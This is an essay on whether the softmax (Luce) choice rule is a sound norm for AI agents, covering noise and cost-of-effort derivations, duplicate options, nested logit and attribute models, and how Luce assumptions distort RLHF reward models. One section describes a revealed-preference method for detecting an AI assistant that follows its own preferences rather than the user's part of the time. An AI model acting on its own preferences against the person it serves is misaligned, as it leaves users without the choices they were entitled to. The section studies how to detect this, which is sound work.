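Pitis concedes that his axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable" and takes its value as a premise. He suggests that a fuller account might start from an agent that has noisy estimates of each action's value and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Under suitable conditions, repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy estimates may produce errors that approximately follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. If each action's error is independent and exactly Gumbel, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule, and the expected value of its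 highest estimate is the log-sum value plus a constant. Pitis notes that someone would still have to justify this noise model and show how it carries over from one decision to the next.

Whether such an account could justify the bonus depends on what the noise is. Suppose the commuter's car and train each look worth 3 or 1 each morning, independently and with equal probability, and she takes whichever looks better. The higher of the two figures is 3 on three mornings out of four, so it averages 2.5.

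| What the figures reflect | Average highest figure | Average value of the trip she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences from day to day | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Errors about two trips always worth 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

If the differences are real, the extra 0.5 is the value of flexibility that Kreps described, and a lottery with the same frequencies wouldn't provide it. If they are errors, the extra 0.5 exists only in her expectations, and her colleague's lottery is exactly as good. Noise in the estimates can therefore explain why an agent chooses at random without giving it any reason to value its own choices above a lottery.

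Real differences between options would also remove the bonus for copies. Two identical cars are good or bad on the same days, so a second one adds nothing. The log-sum value gives a bonus for the second car because it treats every option as if it varied independently of the others. On this account, 1/β measures how much the options vary, so a designer would need to use a larger β at nodes where little can change and remove the bonus where the agent already knows what each option is worth.

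## Do other derivations of the same rule make it a norm?

Pitis also defends the softmax rule by citing six earlier derivations of it from psychology, economics and information theory. He calls their agreement "evidence of the Boltzmann form's structural importance". He makes this argument while discussing when designers should use the rule, so he seems to intend it as a reason for using it.

Agreement between derivations is good evidence only if they start from different assumptions. Three of the six derivations assume ratio independence, so they can't support it. One is about drawing inferences from limited evidence, which is a question about belief rather than choice. The other two assume that processing information uses resources.

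To make the rule a norm, a derivation also has to give an agent a reason to follow it. If a derivation explains the agent's random choices as mistakes, it predicts that the agent will follow the softmax rule but doesn't show that the agent should.

### Noise that produces the rule

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing options perceives each one's value with a normally distributed random error and picks the one whose value seems highest. Luce showed in his 1959 book that for choices between two options, this model and the choice axiom make almost the same predictions.

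Two other researchers, Holman and Marley, found that the match is exact on every menu if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution. At β = 1, an option of value u then seems worth less than x with probability

exp(−exp(u) × exp(−x)).

The probability that every option on the menu seems worth less than x is the product of these terms, and multiplying them adds the weights exp(u). Each option's chance of seeming best is its weight's share of that total, which is the softmax rule.

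Yellott (1977) proved the converse in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If the errors are independent, all follow the same distribution, and produce choices that satisfy Luce's axiom on menus of two and three options, that distribution must be Gumbel. Menus of two options are not enough, because a few other distributions also satisfy the axiom on those menus.

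Yellott then replaced Luce's axiom with a weaker condition. Suppose a host lets a guest choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a cup of milk. If the host instead offers ten identical cups of each, and the guest still gets only one drink, it seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models like Thurstone's with independent errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this for any number of copies.

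Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the car is worth 1 more than the train. The commuter picks the car 76% of the time when there is one of each, but about 89% of the time when there are ten identical cars and ten identical trains. If the errors are mistakes, the copies help her, because judging each kind of trip ten separate times should help her see which is better. So Yellott's condition, though plausible as a description of someone choosing a drink, isn't an obvious ideal for someone trying to avoid mistakes.

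Ke (2018) points out that the random term could represent either mistakes or changes in taste, and that both readings seem to predict the same choices. But a commuter whose tastes change looks random only to an observer, as in the model by Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki. Neither reading gives her a reason to choose at random, so Yellott's theorem can't give her one either.

### Paying for care

A second kind of derivation starts from the effort it takes to avoid mistakes. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, give the example of packing for a trip. Rechecking the suitcase makes it less likely that you have forgotten something but takes time, so it makes sense to check more carefully before a long journey than before a night away.

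They measure the cost of care by how far a person's choices are from completely random. On a menu of n options, entropy is at most log n, so someone whose choices have entropy H maximises

(average value) − F × (log n − H),

where F is the cost of reducing entropy by one unit. If F is the same on every menu, the solution is the softmax rule with β = 1/F. Steverson and colleagues credit Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull with proving in 2002 that this version of the model is equivalent to Luce's axiom.

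For the commuter, with the car worth 2, the train 1 and the bus 0, the figures at F = 1 are:

| Policy | Average value | Cost of care | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Softmax | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Each trip 1/3 of the time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This does justify the softmax rule for someone who really has to put in this effort to choose carefully. Always driving would improve her trips by 0.42 on average, but the extra care would take effort worth 0.83. The justification doesn't extend to a program that has already calculated the three values, because picking the highest usually takes no more computation than drawing one at random.

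Even for the commuter, the rule is only the best response to a limitation. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the cost falls when a person has more time to decide. If extra time cut the commuter's cost from 1 to 1/3, she would drive 95% of the time instead of 67%, and with unlimited time she would always drive.

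The cost of care also leads to a different value for the choice node. The commuter's net value of 1.31 is her log-sum value of 2.41 minus log 3, which is the mellowmax value that Pitis's axioms rule out. The two valuations disagree about what would improve her morning:

| Situation | Value with a cost of care | Log-sum value |
|---|---|---|
| All three trips, β = 1 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| No bus, β = 1 | 1.62 | 2.31 |
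| All three trips, β = 3 | 1.65 | 2.02 |

If care takes effort, the commuter is better off without the bus, because she no longer has to avoid taking it by mistake. She also gains when care takes less effort and β rises. But both changes lower the log-sum value of her morning. Mattsson and Weibull's model therefore supports Pitis's choice probabilities but not the entropy bonus he attaches to them.

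### Paying for information

In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, an agent doesn't know what her options are worth but can ask any questions she likes before choosing. Asking lowers her payoff by λ times the expected fall in the entropy of her beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she needs. She then takes the option that looks best given the answers.

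If the options turn out to be worth v(1), v(2) and so on, her best strategy is to choose option i with probability

w(i) × exp(v(i)/λ) / (sum of w(j) × exp(v(j)/λ) over all options j).

The weight w(i) is her overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over everything she thinks might be true. The best weights are those that maximise the average of

λ × log(sum of w(j) × exp(v(j)/λ)).

If she knows nothing beforehand that distinguishes the options, all the weights are equal and she follows the ordinary softmax rule with β = 1/λ. Otherwise she favours options that looked promising before she asked anything. She never takes an option that she knows is always worse than another, whereas someone following the ordinary softmax rule sometimes would.

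Matějka and McKay illustrate the model with a traveller who knows that the train is worth 1/2. A red bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and she thinks both equally likely. Let λ be 1/2, and suppose the red bus is in fact fast. If a blue bus with the same chance of being fast is added to the menu, her choices depend on how its speed is related to that of the red one:

| Blue bus | Chance she takes the train | Chance under softmax with β = 2 |
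|---|---|---|
| Not running | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Always as fast as the red bus | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Fast only when the red bus is slow | 0 | 0.24 |

In the second case the blue bus is a duplicate. She knows in advance that it doesn't matter which bus she takes, so she treats the two as a single option and can divide the remaining probability of 0.73 between them as she likes. No division satisfies Luce's axiom. If she had only the train and one bus to choose from, she would take the bus 73% of the time, so the axiom requires each bus to be 2.7 times as likely as the train when both are available, but the two buses together are only 2.7 times as likely.

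In the last case one of the buses is always fast, so she ignores the train and tries to find out which bus it is. Her chance of taking the red bus when it is fast rises from 0.73 to 0.88, because learning more is worthwhile when a mistake lowers her utility by 1 instead of 1/2. The odds of red bus to train change completely, as they should given what she can learn and how hard it is to learn.

An extra option can even make her start taking one that she previously ignored. Suppose the traveller visits another city where these are the values:

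| Trip | Clear road (3 days in 4) | Roadworks (1 day in 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0 | 1 |
| Train | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car | 2 | −2 |

If she can choose only between the bus and the train, with λ still at 1/2, it isn't worth checking for roadworks, so she takes the train every day. Once she can hire a car, the roadworks matter much more and she checks. She then drives on about 99% of clear days, takes the bus on about 99% of days with roadworks, and never takes the train.

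She violates regularity, because adding the car makes her more likely to take the bus. She also violates contraction consistency, because she sometimes takes the bus from the full menu but never takes it when the car is removed. She isn't choosing with the same information from both menus, and one could defend her on that ground, as with the diner who learns from the menu that the kitchen is good. But her information differs because the menu changed what was worth knowing, and an agent that has to give something up to get information can't avoid that.

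Matějka and McKay do derive their formula from a condition resembling Luce's. For a fixed menu and fixed prior beliefs, the odds between two options don't depend on how good a third turns out to be. This condition is weaker than ratio independence, because removing the third option changes what the agent decides to investigate, while a poor result comes too late to change that decision.

### When care costs more on some menus

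Steverson and colleagues also change the model in which care takes effort by letting F depend on the menu. They suggest that picking the right item from a drawer of similar clothes may take more effort than picking up the only laptop in the house. The agent still follows a softmax rule on each menu, but β, which equals 1/F, can now differ between menus.

They prove that this model is equivalent to a version of divisive normalisation with Gumbel noise, in which F scales down the values. Webb and colleagues use divisive normalisation to explain people's snack choices.

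Suppose F is one-sixth of the total value of the menu. On the scale where the car is worth 3, the train 2 and the bus 1, the commuter's probabilities are:

| Menu | F | Car | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Car and train | 5/6 | 0.769 | 0.231 | – |
| Car and bus | 2/3 | 0.953 | – | 0.047 |

Removing the bus raises her odds of choosing the car over the train from 2.7:1 to 3.3:1. Adding the train to a menu of car and bus nearly doubles her chance of taking the bus, because choosing carefully takes more effort when the menu's total value is higher. She violates both ratio independence and regularity, yet on each menu she makes the best possible trade-off between the quality of her trip and the effort of choosing carefully.

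The result doesn't show that the cost of care should depend on total value. Adding 10 to every value leaves VNM preferences unchanged, but it would raise F from 1 to 6 on the full menu and make the commuter's choices much more random. A designer would need evidence that the agent's cost of care does depend on total value.

A more ordinary reason for the cost to vary is a limit on how much care an agent can take. Matějka and McKay note that a fixed limit on attention has the same effect as a constant price for information within one problem, but not across problems, and the same is true of a limit on care. Suppose the commuter can reduce entropy by at most 0.27 each morning, which is what she uses at β = 1 with all three trips available. If the bus stops running, she can use all 0.27 to choose between the car and the train, and the odds of car to train rise from 2.7:1 to about 5.6:1. So even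 an agent with a fixed limit on care should break Luce's axiom.

### Costs that lead to other rules

Entropy is only one way to measure the cost of care. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, consider an agent who maximises

sum of (u(a) × p(a) − c(p(a))) over all options a,

where u(a) is the value of option a and c is a convex function, so that each further increase in an option's probability costs more than the last. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing. For any two options that she sometimes chooses, this means

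u(a) − u(b) = c′(p(a)) − c′(p(b)),

where c′ is the slope of c. If c(p) is (1/β) × p log p, the right side becomes (1/β) × log(p(a)/p(b)). The difference in value then determines the odds on every menu, and the agent follows the softmax rule.

With c(p) = −log p, which the economist John Harsanyi used in 1973, the right side is 1/p(b) − 1/p(a) instead. One option worth 1 and several worth 0 then give these results:

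| Number of options worth 0 | Chance of the best option | Chance of each other option | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 1.10 |

On a long menu, the agent hardly distinguishes the best option from the others. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that this might describe someone who takes less care over options she is unlikely to choose. All additive costs of this kind share a weaker condition, which they call Ordinal IIA, under which one can rescale the probabilities so that their ratios stay constant across menus. Luce's axiom is the special case where no rescaling is necessary, and it holds only if the cost is entropy.

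Assuming that information is costly doesn't single out the softmax rule either. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for given prior beliefs, the agent's choices can match those of any model that adds random noise to each option's value if the cost of information is measured in other ways. Matějka and McKay themselves say that their results "depend crucially" on the entropy cost.

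Fudenberg and colleagues also offer an interpretation in which the agent wants to choose at random. She is unsure how good each option is, and imagines an opponent who gives each one a bonus chosen to leave her as badly off as possible. The opponent faces a penalty for small bonuses, so he keeps them for the options she is most likely to choose. For a particular penalty, her best response is the softmax rule. At β = 1, he gives the commuter a bonus of 0.41 for driving, 1.41 for the train and 2.41 for the bus. Every trip is then worth 2.41 including its bonus, so she has no reason to change her probabilities.

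Some people do seem to choose at random deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which most subjects gave different answers when they faced the same choice several times in a row, knowing that it would repeat. Many said they didn't know which option was best, and 29% chose to pay for a coin toss. Hedging against an imagined opponent could explain this, but it is a poor reason for an agent that knows its Q-values to randomize, and a different penalty on the opponent would lead to a different rule.

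### Agreement on a formula

Steverson and colleagues observe that any nonzero probabilities on a single menu are compatible with Luce's axiom. Two derivations can therefore give the same formula on every menu, yet one can satisfy the axiom while the other violates it because its weights or β change with the menu. This happens with costly information and with a cost of care that depends on the menu.

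The derivations from cost are also less independent than they look. They reach the exponential form because they all measure cost by entropy, and Steverson and colleagues note that their model with a constant F is a special case of rational inattention. The agreement among these derivations is good evidence that the exponential form suits agents with this kind of cost, but much weaker evidence that agents in general should follow that form.

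Another derivation of Luce's rule has not always persuaded economists to keep it. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) derive Luce's model from a notion of random preference, but then replace it with a model based on the options' attributes because of well-known difficulties with Luce's.

A designer who wants to justify constant odds by the effort of choosing carefully has to show that a unit of entropy corresponds to the same effort on every menu. For an agent penalized for acquiring information, it would be enough that the penalty per unit is constant and that nothing distinguishes the options in advance. These conditions depend on the particular agent and its task, and an engineer can check them. Where they fail, the reasoning that led to the softmax rule implies that the agent should let its odds change.

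## When does the axiom tell an agent to do the wrong thing?

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a listener choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony. Suppose she picks the Debussy 60% of the time. Someone then adds a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor, which she likes exactly as much as the first. We would expect her to keep picking the Debussy about 60% of the time, because she is still choosing between a quartet and a symphony. But under Luce's axiom, choice probabilities are proportional to fixed weights, here 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording, so the probability of picking the Debussy must fall to 3/7, or about 43%.

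Later writers replaced the records with a train and buses of different colours. In the version that Gul and colleagues use, a traveller chooses a bus over the train 60% of the time, whatever the colour of the bus. Given three buses and the train, she might take each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Under the axiom, she would take the train only 18% of the time.

Such cases are a manageable problem when the axiom is used to describe people. Experiments confirmed that similar options mostly take choices from each other, and theorists built models that allow for it. An agent programmed to keep its odds constant will never make choices that contradict the axiom, so its choices can't reveal the problem. It will keep acting on the wrong probabilities until someone objects to the results.

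### Ten ways of saying the same thing

In an example from Pitis, a language model has eleven possible replies to a question and rates them all equally good. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the eleventh says something different. The softmax rule gives each reply a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases get 91% between them and the different reply gets 9%. If the ten paraphrases were a single reply, each message would get 50%. Someone who asks the question ten times has a 39% chance of never seeing the second message, compared with 0.1% if the two messages were equally likely.

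Raising β doesn't help, because β magnifies differences in value and all the replies here have the same value. For the same reason, the agent loses nothing by its own estimates, so the 91% is consistent with expected utility theory. The problem is that the 91% can defeat the designer's purpose in having the agent choose at random. If she wanted users to see a range of views, or wanted to try out replies whose true value is uncertain, ten wordings of one view do little to help.

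When the copied option is worse than the others, adding copies also lowers the average value of the agent's choices. If the car is worth 2 and each bus 0, the commuter's trips at β = 1 average 1.76 with one bus but 0.85 with ten identical buses. A higher β would make up for this, but how much higher it must be depends on the number of copies.

### Grouping similar options

The nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, deals with copies by sorting the options into groups. The agent first chooses a group, with probability proportional to exp(μ × W), where W is the log-sum value of the group's members and μ is a parameter. It then chooses an option within that group using the softmax rule with parameter β.

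In Pitis's example, let every reply be worth q. The group of ten paraphrases is then worth q + (log 10)/β, and the different reply, alone in its group, is worth q. The odds between the groups are

exp(μ × (log 10)/β) = 10^(μ/β).

| μ/β | Ten paraphrases together | Each paraphrase | Different reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1/2 | 76% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 1/4 | 64% | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1/10 | 56% | 5.6% | 44% |

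When μ equals β, splitting the choice into two steps gives the same probabilities as ordinary softmax, as with the commuter's staged choices. As μ/β falls, the paraphrases take more probability from each other and less from the different reply.

No positive ratio gives exactly half, but the designer can get close in two ways. Lowering μ makes the agent choose between groups almost at random, so it would pick even a bad message nearly half the time. Raising β inside the group makes the agent pick the best paraphrase almost every time. This does no harm if the paraphrases really are interchangeable, so it is safer than lowering μ.

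The nested model keeps part of Luce's axiom. Adding or removing options never changes the odds between two paraphrases, and it changes the odds between options in different groups only when one of those two groups gains or loses a member. The different reply is exactly as likely as the paraphrase when the menu has only one paraphrase. With ten paraphrases and a ratio of one half, it is about three times as likely as any one paraphrase.

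### Choosing by attributes

A grouping of this kind puts each option in one group, but options can overlap in several ways. Gul and colleagues imagine three airlines. The first flies to destinations A and B, the second only to A, and the third only to B. A traveller likes A and B equally and doesn't care which airline she takes. Grouping the first airline with the second would ignore the destination it shares with the third, and grouping it with the third would ignore the one it shares with the second.

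In their attribute rule, the person first picks an attribute and then an option that has it. Each attribute x has a weight w(x), and a whole number η(x, s) measures how strongly option s has that attribute. The probability of choosing s from menu A is the sum, over all the attributes x that s has, of

[w(x) / (total weight of the attributes found on A)] × [η(x, s) / (total of η(x, t) over all options t on A)].

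Let the destinations have equal weight, and let every η be 1 or 0. If only the first two airlines are available, the traveller picks the destination they both serve half the time and splits those trips equally between them. For the other destination she has to take the first airline, so she takes it 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the time overall. By the same reasoning, she takes it 3/4 of the time when only the first and third airlines are available, and half the time when all three are. Under Luce's axiom, the two figures of 3/4 imply weights of 3, 1 and 1, which would give the first airline 3/5 of her trips when all three are available.

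In the bus example, a weight of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "train" gives the traveller's 60% for bus and 40% for train, however many colours of bus are on offer. In Pitis's example, if each message is an attribute and the two messages have equal weight, the different reply gets 50% and each paraphrase gets 5%. When no two options share an attribute, the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

### Who decides which options are the same?

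Gul and colleagues infer the options' attributes from a person's choices. A red bus and a yellow bus are duplicates for her if swapping one for the other on any menu doesn't change her chances of choosing any other option. If she cares about colour, they may not be duplicates, even if they are mechanically identical. Duplicates and attributes are therefore properties "of the choice rule and not of the objects".

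This works for a description, where the choices already exist. A designer can't apply the definition to an agent she hasn't built, because she is still deciding its choice rule. She could study the people the agent will serve, but they may disagree about what counts as one option. Someone who wants a fact would treat ten paraphrases as one option, while an editor looking for the right sentence would treat them as ten. For the editor, a 9% chance of choosing the eleventh reply may be fair.

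Defenders of the polite guest preserved contraction consistency by treating one apple as two different options. Here a defender of Luce's axiom has to merge ten replies into one, which takes the same kind of judgment about which differences matter. If replies are merged when they are similar enough, a small edit can push one paraphrase just past the limit. The menu then has three options instead of two, and the probability of the different reply drops from 50% to 33%, even though that reply hasn't changed. Nested logit can reduce this drop, but only if the designer decides how similar the options in each group are.

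The axiom can still guide an agent once somebody has settled what the options are. But in Pitis's example, the result depends almost entirely on how the replies are grouped. The different reply has a 9% chance of being chosen when there are eleven options and a 50% chance when there are two, and both figures satisfy the axiom.

Merging copies on each menu may not be enough when an agent chooses in sequence. Suppose a delivery robot can make five moves, each one block north or east, and has two equally good destinations. Closed streets stop it from ending up anywhere else. One destination is three blocks east and two north, and the robot can reach it by ten routes. The other is five blocks east and has only one route. If the robot uses the softmax rule and the log-sum value without discounting, it takes all eleven routes equally often, so it goes to the first destination 91% of the time. No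 menu contains a duplicate to merge, because going north and going east are different moves.

For sequences, Gul and colleagues suggest treating a choice's possible outcomes as its attributes. If we apply their rule to the robot's complete routes and weight the destinations equally, the robot goes to each destination half the time. The designer then needs to know which outcomes, as well as which actions, count as the same.

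### When a description of raters becomes an instruction

Developers of language models often use Luce's axiom without meaning it as a norm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible replies and pick the one they like best. A program called a reward model learns to score replies to match those picks. The usual method assumes that raters follow Luce's rule, with exp(score) as the weight of each reply. The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores. The assumption is meant to describe raters, but any error in it affects what the language model learns to do.

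*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of reply, 40% want another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If each rater sees one reply of each kind, the majority's kind wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. If raters instead see two replies of the majority's kind and one of the other, the majority splits its votes, and the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Under Luce's rule, the only scores that fit these shares put the minority's reply ahead by log(4/3), or about 0.29, so a language model trained on them learns to produce the kind of reply most raters don't want.

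Xu and colleagues also work out when this happens if a language model generates the replies that raters see. Let s be the chance that it produces the majority's kind, and k the number of replies in each comparison. Among comparisons that include both kinds, the majority's kind makes up an average share of

(s − s^k) / (1 − s^k − (1 − s)^k).

They prove that, for three or more replies and under simplifying assumptions, training with enough data goes wrong if the proportion of people who prefer that kind is below this share. With s = 0.8 the thresholds are:

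| Replies per comparison | Share of people who must prefer the majority's kind |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

For k = 2 the formula gives 1/2 whatever s is, so any majority is large enough. For longer lists, the threshold rises with s. A language model that already tends to write what most people want therefore makes the error more likely, because it puts more replies on the list that split the majority's vote.

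They found the same reversal in an experiment with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers, and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who preferred an informative answer 70% of the time. When each comparison had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each had one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the short answers higher. The three informative answers split 70% of the choices, so each got only about 23%, against 30% for the short one.

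That result comes from one question with simulated raters, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method, which fits scores to pairs. But it can be serious in other methods that use pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the whole range of people's preferences, uses the language model's own probabilities as the weights in Luce's rule. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in 100. When people compare single replies, they choose any wording of the first idea over any wording of the second by 3 to 2, so each wording of the first gets a weight of 3 and each wording of the second gets a weight of 2. The total weights are then 10 × 3 = 30 and 100 × 2 = 200, so the model gives the more popular idea only 13% of the time. A longer message can usually be worded in more ways, so Xu and colleagues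 expect the method to favour long answers.

The usual final step of training offers some protection against copies. As Pitis explains, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which gives

π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(β × q(a)),

where π₀(a) is the probability of reply a before this training. This is still Luce's rule, but the weights now include the starting probabilities. If the program began by giving the different reply a probability of 1/2 and each of ten paraphrases 1/20, and all eleven have equal scores, those probabilities stay as they are. The protection depends on the starting probabilities being reasonable, and it does nothing about a reward model that has learned the wrong scores.

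### Copies in the comparisons

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even a reward model trained on pairs can change its ranking when someone adds near-copies of a reply to the data. This can happen when raters have different preferences. The standard method fits one set of scores to all raters and ranks replies by how often each wins on average against the others in the data, so adding copies of one reply gives more weight to the other replies' results against it.

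For example, suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | art | food | romance |
| 10% | food | romance | art |

The romance description beats the art description with 70% of raters and the food description with 60%, so it averages 65%. Art beats food with 90% but romance with only 30%, so it averages 60%. Adding a second food description, almost identical to the first, lowers romance's average to 63% and raises art's to 70%. Art then ranks first, although 70% of raters still prefer romance to art.

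Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting the replies. A reply's weight is the share of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the data. In their example, three replies at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and gives the third and its copy a combined weight of 0.42. They prove that if people value similar replies similarly, a close enough copy has almost no effect on the scores.

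Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the highest average score from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the weighted method. They built the example to illustrate the problem, and they caution that it isn't evidence of how common such copies are in practice.

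Their method uses a measure of distance between texts to determine whether they count as the same, and the developer has to choose that measure. "The museum is open" and "the museum is not open" differ by one word, so a poor measure might treat them as near-copies even though a visitor would value them very differently.

Another approach is to combine people's preferences with a maximal lottery. This voting rule gives each option a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities beats it, on average, in majority votes between pairs. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a program trained by the standard method almost always chose the majority's favourite of two options, but switched to the other when the researchers added a third. A maximal lottery chose the majority's favourite both times. In the Paris example it would always pick romance,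 with or without the extra description, because romance wins every pairwise vote. Independence here concerns which option a group should choose, as in Arrow's work on voting, and not constant odds. Pitis would keep scores but group similar replies with a nested logit model, which he believes nobody has yet developed for this kind of training.

### Changing odds as evidence of a second preference

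Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses violations of ratio independence to estimate how often an AI system follows the preferences of the person it chooses for. In his model, the system applies Luce's rule, using the person's weights with probability α and its own weights otherwise. He proves that its overall choices satisfy ratio independence only if α is 0 or 1, or if the two sets of weights are proportional. So if the odds between two options change with the menu, the system must have preferences that differ from the person's and follow the person's only some of the time.

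Suppose an assistant books trips for the commuter whose weights are 6 for the car, 3 for the train and 1 for the bus. Its own weights are 1, 3 and 6, and α is 1/2:

| Whose choices | Menu | Car | Train | Bus | Odds of car to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | all three | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Assistant on its own | all three | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Assistant as observed | all three | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 |
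| Assistant as observed | no bus | 0.46 | 0.54 | – | 0.85 |

An analyst who also knows the commuter's own choices can work out α. She subtracts α times the commuter's probabilities from the assistant's on each menu, and looks for the value of α that makes the remaining odds of car to train the same on both menus. Here only 1/2 works, and she can then get the assistant's own weights from what remains. If she sees only the assistant's choices, she can usually still recover both sets of weights when there are at least four options, but she can't tell which set is the commuter's.

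The inference could mislead if the person doesn't follow Luce's rule, as Debreu's example shows. Suppose a traveller wants the train half the time and a bus the other half, and doesn't care about the bus's colour. A perfectly faithful assistant books the train 50% of the time and each of two buses 25%. Because it treats the buses as one option, the odds of the train to the remaining bus fall from 2:1 to even when one bus stops running. An analyst who sees only these bookings could fit them almost exactly with α = 1/2 and two sets of weights, one nearly all on the train and the other nearly all on the buses. She would wrongly conclude that the assistant follows its own preferences half the time.

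### When the options are distinct

Debreu's objection doesn't apply when the options have nothing relevant in common, and the axiom then has a practical advantage. Suppose an assistant chooses at random among twenty unrelated tools, such as a calculator and a calendar, and an engineer adds a translator. With one weight per tool, she has to set only the translator's, and the odds among the old tools stay as she tested them. If the calendar goes offline, she doesn't have to change any weights. Under the nested logit model she would also have to put the translator in a group, which could change the odds between that group's members and the other tools. Pitis considers the axiom's modularity valuable for agents that people assemble from parts or keep extending.

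Modularity is a reason to prefer Luce's rule to other random rules, but an agent that always takes the option with the highest value has the same advantage, because its engineer also needs only one number for each new tool.

Even when the odds between options stay constant, the agent chooses the best option less often as worse options are added. At β = 1, it has a 42% chance of choosing an option worth 2 over ten distinct options worth 0 each, but only a 7% chance against a hundred. To keep the chance at 42% against a hundred, the engineer would have to raise β to about 2.15, which changes the odds between every pair of options with different values.

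Pitis suggests testing whether a choice rule satisfies the axiom by calculating log(π(a)/π(b)) for two actions, a and b, on several menus that contain both. If the result changes when other actions are added or removed, the rule violates the axiom.

A softmax agent with fixed values always passes the test, so testing it can't show whether softmax suits the task. A designer learns more by writing down the probabilities she would want on a few menus and testing those. In the example with eleven replies, she might want even odds between the different reply and a single paraphrase. With all ten paraphrases on the menu, she might want 50% for the different reply and 5% for each paraphrase. The logarithm of the odds of the different reply against that single paraphrase then rises from 0 to 2.3, so the behaviour she wants fails the test. A softmax agent that gave even odds on the first menu would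 pass, but it would give the different reply only 9% on the second.
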